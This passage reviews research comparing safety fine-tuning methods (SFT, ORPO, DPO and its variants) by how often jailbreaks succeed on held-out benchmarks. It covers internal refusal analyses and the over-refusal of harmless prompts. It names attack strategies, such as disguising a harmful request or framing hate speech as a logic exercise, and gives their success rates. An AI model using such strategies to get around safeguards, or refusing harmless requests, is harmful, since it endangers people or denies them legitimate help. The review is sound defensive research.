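| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, before training | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
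| Qwen, before training | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO had by far the lowest ASR on WildJailbreak for all three models. It also had the lowest on StrongREJECT, though for Qwen the three methods were too close there to separate reliably. (A summary table in the paper's appendix credits reasoning with the largest fall in ASR, which these results contradict.)

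Reasoning cut Llama's StrongREJECT ASR from 34.3% to 6.7% but hardly changed its WildJailbreak ASR. Most of the StrongREJECT formats put a fixed template around a request that is still plainly harmful, and a model that starts by describing the request may recognize the harm despite the template. WildJailbreak prompts often disguise the harm itself. In one of the paper's examples, the Llama model reasoned that a disguised request for misinformation was safe and then complied.

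The ORPO models refused fewer safe prompts than the ordinary SFT models did, so their low ASR doesn't seem to come from refusing everything. But that comparison relies on a list of refusal phrases, and the models may have learned different phrases. GPT-4o also appears to have written the safe responses for the SFT runs, while ORPO's pairs came from the original BeaverTails. Kim and Kim's experiments showed that the wording of safe responses can greatly change over-refusal, so the loss may not explain why the ORPO models refused fewer safe prompts.

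ORPO also had the advantage of more safety data, with 11,179 pairs built from the 4,000 safety prompts used for SFT. If the pairs cover only those prompts, each prompt appeared about 2.8 times on average, with different responses. It is unclear whether ORPO training kept the 16,000 Alpaca prompts. Safety examples made up 20% of the SFT data, and they would make up 41% of ORPO's data with the Alpaca prompts and 100% without them. Either way, ORPO differed from SFT in both its loss and its larger share of safety examples. Running SFT on the 11,179 chosen responses would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

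### What the internal analysis adds

Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether the three methods produce refusals differently inside the model. They estimated a refusal direction for each model from 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning.

To find the parts of the model that cause refusals, they used activation patching. The program runs the model on a harmful prompt but replaces the activation at one layer, or one component of a layer, with the activation from a harmless prompt. If s is the model's preference for a refusal token over a compliance token, the effect of the replacement is

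effect = (s after patching − s on the harmful prompt) ÷ (s on the harmless prompt − s on the harmful prompt)

An effect of 1 means that this single replacement makes the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt, and 0 means that the replacement changes nothing. A negative effect means that the component was suppressing refusal.

In Llama after SFT, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had the largest effect, −0.33. The same head's effect was −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. ASR is also highest after SFT and lowest after ORPO, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may be connected to the head's effect. They also argue that the SFT models are vulnerable to attacks such as role play because refusal is concentrated in attention heads.

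The results for Gemma don't support this explanation. After both SFT and ORPO, refusal in Gemma was spread evenly over many components, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47, and the two refusal directions were similar. Yet WildJailbreak ASR was 44.2% after SFT and 3.4% after ORPO. This analysis doesn't show why ORPO was so much safer on unseen requests. One reason may be that the 256 harmful prompts are direct requests, so the analysis only shows how a model refuses easy cases.

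Steering experiments are more informative about requests that the models fail to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues added a multiple of the refusal direction to the activations while the model answered 250 WildJailbreak prompts. For Gemma after SFT with reasoning, steering lowered ASR by 18.8 points at the layers where the direction was strongest, and by 5.8 points at the later layers with the largest causal effects. Gemma's accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed stable, so the steering hadn't simply broken the model. This suggests that a model can comply with an unseen request even though a modest change to its activations would make it refuse. It doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm, because the same change might also make it refuse more harmless requests.

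The gains on the other two models are harder to interpret because steering also reduced their accuracy, and a model that can no longer answer simple questions is unlikely to give useful harmful answers. Steering Qwen after SFT reduced ASR by 28.2 points, but steering Qwen at those layers also caused its general-knowledge accuracy to collapse. Strong steering reduced Llama's accuracy after SFT from 35.5% to zero.

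### The evidence that ORPO generalises poorly

Janiak and colleagues started with a version of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, that had been through SFT on ordinary instructions. They trained it further on 9,686 general examples and 10,796 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response. They compared ORPO, KTO and DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that needs a separate reward model. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 responses from the unchanged SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

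The tests used held-out PKU-SafeRLHF requests, 700 requests from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor, another safety dataset. Llama-3.1-70B compared each response with a reference answer. The share of harmful requests that the models answered, at a low sampling temperature, was as follows (in %):

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without safety data | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
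| Best of 16 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

Janiak and colleagues base their conclusion on a safety score, which they calculate as

score = 1 − (harmful requests answered + responses judged harmful + harmless requests refused) ÷ 3

with each quantity as a share between 0 and 1. From the familiar requests to BeaverTails, ORPO's score fell from 0.940 to 0.731 and DPO's from 0.982 to 0.905. On DataAdvisor, ORPO scored 0.665 and DPO 0.982. The third term is close to zero for every method, so the score makes the declines look about a third smaller than they are. ORPO's score fell by 21 points on BeaverTails, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 32.

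They suggest that ORPO generalises poorly because of the cross-entropy term in its loss. This may be true, but the experiment can't show it, because no run used cross-entropy on the safety data alone. Each safety pair had a response labelled safe, so the poor generalisation here doesn't seem to come from chosen responses that are sometimes harmful, which is one explanation for ORPO's poor result on Falcon 11B.

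Best-of-16 sampling and PPO used the same reward model, yet best-of-16 sampling answered 88.1% of DataAdvisor's harmful requests and the PPO model answered 0.4%. The reward model could therefore guide reinforcement learning towards refusals that carried over to these requests, but it could do little when none of the SFT model's 16 responses was a refusal. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the 16 responses more varied, reduced the share of requests that best-of-16 sampling answered to 73.9%.

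The quality of refusals carried over to unfamiliar requests less well than refusing itself. Janiak and colleagues also measured whether safe replies explained the danger or offered alternatives as well as the reference answer did. DPO's score fell from 0.90 on familiar requests to 0.56 on both outside datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. ORPO's fell from 0.66 to 0.22 on BeaverTails and 0.11 on DataAdvisor. DataAdvisor's reference answers are unusually detailed, which must explain some of the drop there.

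### Why the two conclusions differ

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test DPO, KTO or PPO, and Janiak and colleagues didn't test SFT with safety data. SFT and ORPO are the only methods that appear in both papers, and ORPO was the safer of the two in both. The papers' findings are compatible, since ORPO can be safer than two kinds of SFT and less safe than three other methods that learn from preferences.

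The papers also measure generalisation differently. Nguyen and colleagues report ASR on outside requests, while Janiak and colleagues emphasise how much safety drops from familiar to outside requests. A model that answers 50% of familiar harmful requests and 52% of outside ones shows almost no drop, but it is much more dangerous than a model that answers 1% and 10%. Nguyen and colleagues give no ASR for familiar requests, so nobody can calculate the drop for their models.

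The ranking of methods by their drop in refusals also depends on how the drop is calculated. The share of harmful requests that DPO answered was 6.6 times as high on BeaverTails as on the familiar set, compared with 5.3 times for ORPO and 3.3 times for SFT. By that measure, DPO generalised worst to BeaverTails, although it answered the fewest harmful requests. The share of harmful requests a model answers matters more to someone deploying it than how much its refusals drop.

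ORPO let through 39.0% of BeaverTails requests in one experiment and at most 21.8% of WildJailbreak requests in the other, a difference that remains unexplained. One would expect the opposite, because BeaverTails consists mostly of plain questions, while the WildJailbreak prompts are adversarial. BeaverTails also comes from the same research group as PKU-SafeRLHF, so it may not differ much from the LLaMA-7B model's training data. The two experiments used almost the same number of safety pairs (10,796 and 11,179).

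The base model seems a more likely reason. With the same ORPO recipe, Nguyen and colleagues got an ASR of 3.4% for Gemma and 21.8% for Llama-3.1, a more than sixfold difference between two models of similar size and age. LLaMA-7B is older than both and was initially trained on far less text. The training also differed. Janiak and colleagues started from a model that had learned to answer instructions but not to refuse, made five passes over the data instead of three, and gave ORPO's comparison term a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

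The judges could also account for part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, which flags unsafe content, whereas the judge in the other experiment was used to identify answers worse than a reference. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), two safety classifiers gave the untrained Llama-3-8B ASRs of 87.5% and 23.5% on the same HarmBench requests, but they ranked DPO and several of its variants in nearly the same order after training. Different judges can therefore make ASR levels from different papers incomparable without changing which method does best within each paper.

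On the available evidence, ORPO probably blocks more unfamiliar harmful requests than plain SFT but fewer than DPO. In the Falcon experiment, ORPO was far less safe than DPO. It is less clear whether DPO would still block more if both models refused the same number of harmless requests. Janiak and colleagues report that their DPO model refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests on the instruction sets in their main comparison, but these sets contained ordinary instructions rather than harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

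### Keeping refusals while learning another task

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared losses for fine-tuning models that their developers had already trained to refuse. The fine-tuning data covered school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Jailbreaks in five StrongREJECT formats succeeded less often after fine-tuning with ORPO than with DPO. The experiment therefore shows how well different losses preserve existing refusals during task training, but it provides little evidence about how a model learns to refuse in the first place.

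The study compared SFT, DPO and ORPO with three other methods. One penalises divergence from the original model, and another adds a control label to each prompt. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an explicit instruction to misbehave to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will link misbehaviour to such instructions and avoid it otherwise. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the methods had similar attack success rates (ASRs). On mathematics, the differences grew with more training, and ASR rose fastest after SFT and DPO. After 800,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting.

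Much of this evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, ASR was 6.8% for ORPO and 8.5% for SFT, with slightly overlapping confidence intervals. On the other three subjects, the averages for all six methods were between 10.8% and 12.4%, each with a confidence interval of nearly two points either way. These averages include short runs, which probably hide some of the differences that appear with longer training. But the averages conflict with the claim that penalising divergence from the original model limits the damage, because that method had the highest average on mathematics, at 11.5%.

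Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected responses, so training with ORPO or DPO was partly safety training, which gave both one advantage over SFT. This can't explain why ORPO did better than DPO, since both used the same kind of pairs. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's cross-entropy term anchors the model while the comparison pushes it away from unsafe answers.

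Another possibility is that ORPO changed the model less. The model learned the task more slowly with ORPO, and after 800,000 tokens its accuracy on mathematics was 60.0%, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting. A model that learns less of the new task might also keep more of its existing refusals. Comparing the losses at equal accuracy, rather than after equal amounts of training, would test this.

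### DPO variants on four outside benchmarks

Yang and colleagues provide a broader comparison of losses in the DPO family. They trained Llama-3-8B and other models on about 30,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and tested them on held-out requests from that dataset and on four other benchmarks. These are the ASRs for Llama-3-8B according to one of their two judges (in %):

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench | HH-RLHF | SaladBench |
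|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 54.6 | 87.5 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| SFT | 69.9 | 53.5 | 93.5 | 69.3 | 75.1 |
| cDPO | 37.9 | 22.4 | 61.0 | 30.3 | 42.5 |
| DPO | 26.6 | 14.2 | 41.0 | 23.1 | 31.6 |
| IPO | 26.8 | 14.3 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 30.1 |
| rDPO | 6.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Dr.DPO | 4.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| ShaPO, reward version | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The methods ranked in almost the same order on every benchmark, so results on familiar requests predicted results on unfamiliar ones well. Unfamiliar requests weren't consistently harder. SFT made the model no safer, perhaps because some of the preferred responses in this dataset are harmful. DPO's advantage over SFT is therefore probably larger here than it would be with clean refusals. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with DOOR, for example, DPO was less safe than SFT when the attacker supplied a harmful opening.

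The large differences between cDPO, DPO and rDPO are interesting because the three losses are so similar. cDPO and rDPO both assume that a fraction ε of the pairs have their responses the wrong way round. If L is the DPO loss on a pair and L′ is the loss with the two responses swapped, then

cDPO = (1 − ε) × L + ε × L′

rDPO = [(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

Differentiating these shows how each changes the weight in the DPO gradient. DPO's weight is σ(−βm), where m is the margin. It becomes

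cDPO: σ(−βm) − ε

rDPO: σ(−βm) + ε ÷ (1 − 2ε)

With β and ε both at 0.1, the weights are:

| Margin | 0 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| rDPO | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

cDPO stops widening the gap at a margin of about 22 and then narrows it again. DPO fades without quite stopping, and rDPO's weight never falls below 0.125. ASR falls in the same order on all five test sets, which is what one would expect if DPO's fading weight limits how well it teaches refusal. IPO doesn't fit this pattern as neatly. It stops at a target margin, as cDPO does, but was about as safe as DPO, possibly because its target was high enough.

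Because its weight never fades, rDPO can keep lowering the probability of harmful answers indefinitely, as gradient ascent can, and this may also damage the model's output on other text. rDPO and Dr.DPO, another variant designed for unreliable labels, have low ASRs but may also refuse many harmless requests. The main comparison would not detect this because its metrics all measure safety.

ShaPO, which Yang and colleagues propose, tries to make safety training less sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters. It first trains a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe responses using the model's final-layer activations, and selects the 1% of neurons that are most closely aligned with that classifier. In selected training steps, the program then calculates the gradient g of the loss for those neurons' parameters and temporarily moves them by

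ρ × g ÷ ‖g‖

where ρ sets the size of the move. This is approximately the small change that would raise the loss most. The program calculates a new gradient at this worse point and uses it to update the original model. Training therefore favours parameters for which the loss stays low even after a small disturbance.

ShaPO itself accounts for only a small part of the improvement over DPO in the table. When Yang and colleagues added it to plain DPO, average ASR on the outside benchmarks fell from 28.8% to 26.3%. Disturbing all the parameters instead gave 26.8%, and disturbing randomly chosen neurons gave 28.6%. The reward version in the table builds on Dr.DPO and uses a separate reward model to judge the pairs. Most of the improvement comes from Dr.DPO, which alone had an average ASR of 3.7%. Adding the reward model reduced this to 2.3%, and adding ShaPO reduced it further to 1.3%.

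### Leaving out a target group or an attack strategy

Test sets from other sources may still cover harms that appear in the training data. A stricter test removes one kind of request from training and uses it only for evaluation. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) does this for jailbreaks that ask for hate speech. Its 43,961 generated prompts, in English and Portuguese, target 16 minority groups. Each prompt combines a hateful statement, a setting such as history or science fiction, and one of four attack strategies. The strategies are the same for every group, so a model's refusal rates can be compared across groups.

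Before any additional training, the models refused prompts about some groups more often than others. Averaged over 14 models, the defence rate (the share of attacks that failed) was 12 points above the mean for English prompts about Black people and 8 points below it for prompts about disabled people. Defence rates varied more by attack strategy than by group. In English, they averaged about 39% when the prompt hid the request in another language or format, but about 7% when it presented hate speech as an exercise in logic. The fictional setting made little difference.

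Brito and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. The rejected responses were the model's own harmful answers, and the chosen ones were refusals by Gemini. In one run they left out all prompts about Native Americans, and in another they left out the logic strategy:

| Left out of training | Defence rate before | Defence rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Native Americans | 0.32 | 0.73 |
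| Logic strategy | 0.06 | 0.39 |

DPO reduced successful attacks of kinds that the training data didn't contain, by 60% for the new group and by 35% for the new strategy, though most attacks using the new strategy still succeeded. A new group is probably the easier test, since the held-out prompts share their strategies, settings and general style with the training prompts and differ mainly in whom they attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, likewise found that refusals often failed on reworded requests until the training data included reworded examples, and that over-refusal rose with the share of those examples.

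Brito and colleagues conclude that even a small model can learn a general concept of harm. Their results are consistent with this, but the model could instead have learned to refuse any elaborate prompt that resembles their generator's output. Every training pair taught it to refuse. When Lim and colleagues used DPO on Singlish with pairs like this, their model over-refused heavily. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that they had no harmless prompts to test for over-refusal.

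The tests cover only one group and one strategy, and they don't compare DPO with another loss. SFT on the same Gemini refusals might have generalised at least as well. Brito and colleagues could train with each loss and add harmless requests about Native Americans in the same settings and formats. If the model refused the hateful prompts but answered the harmless ones, that would be good evidence it had learned something about harm.
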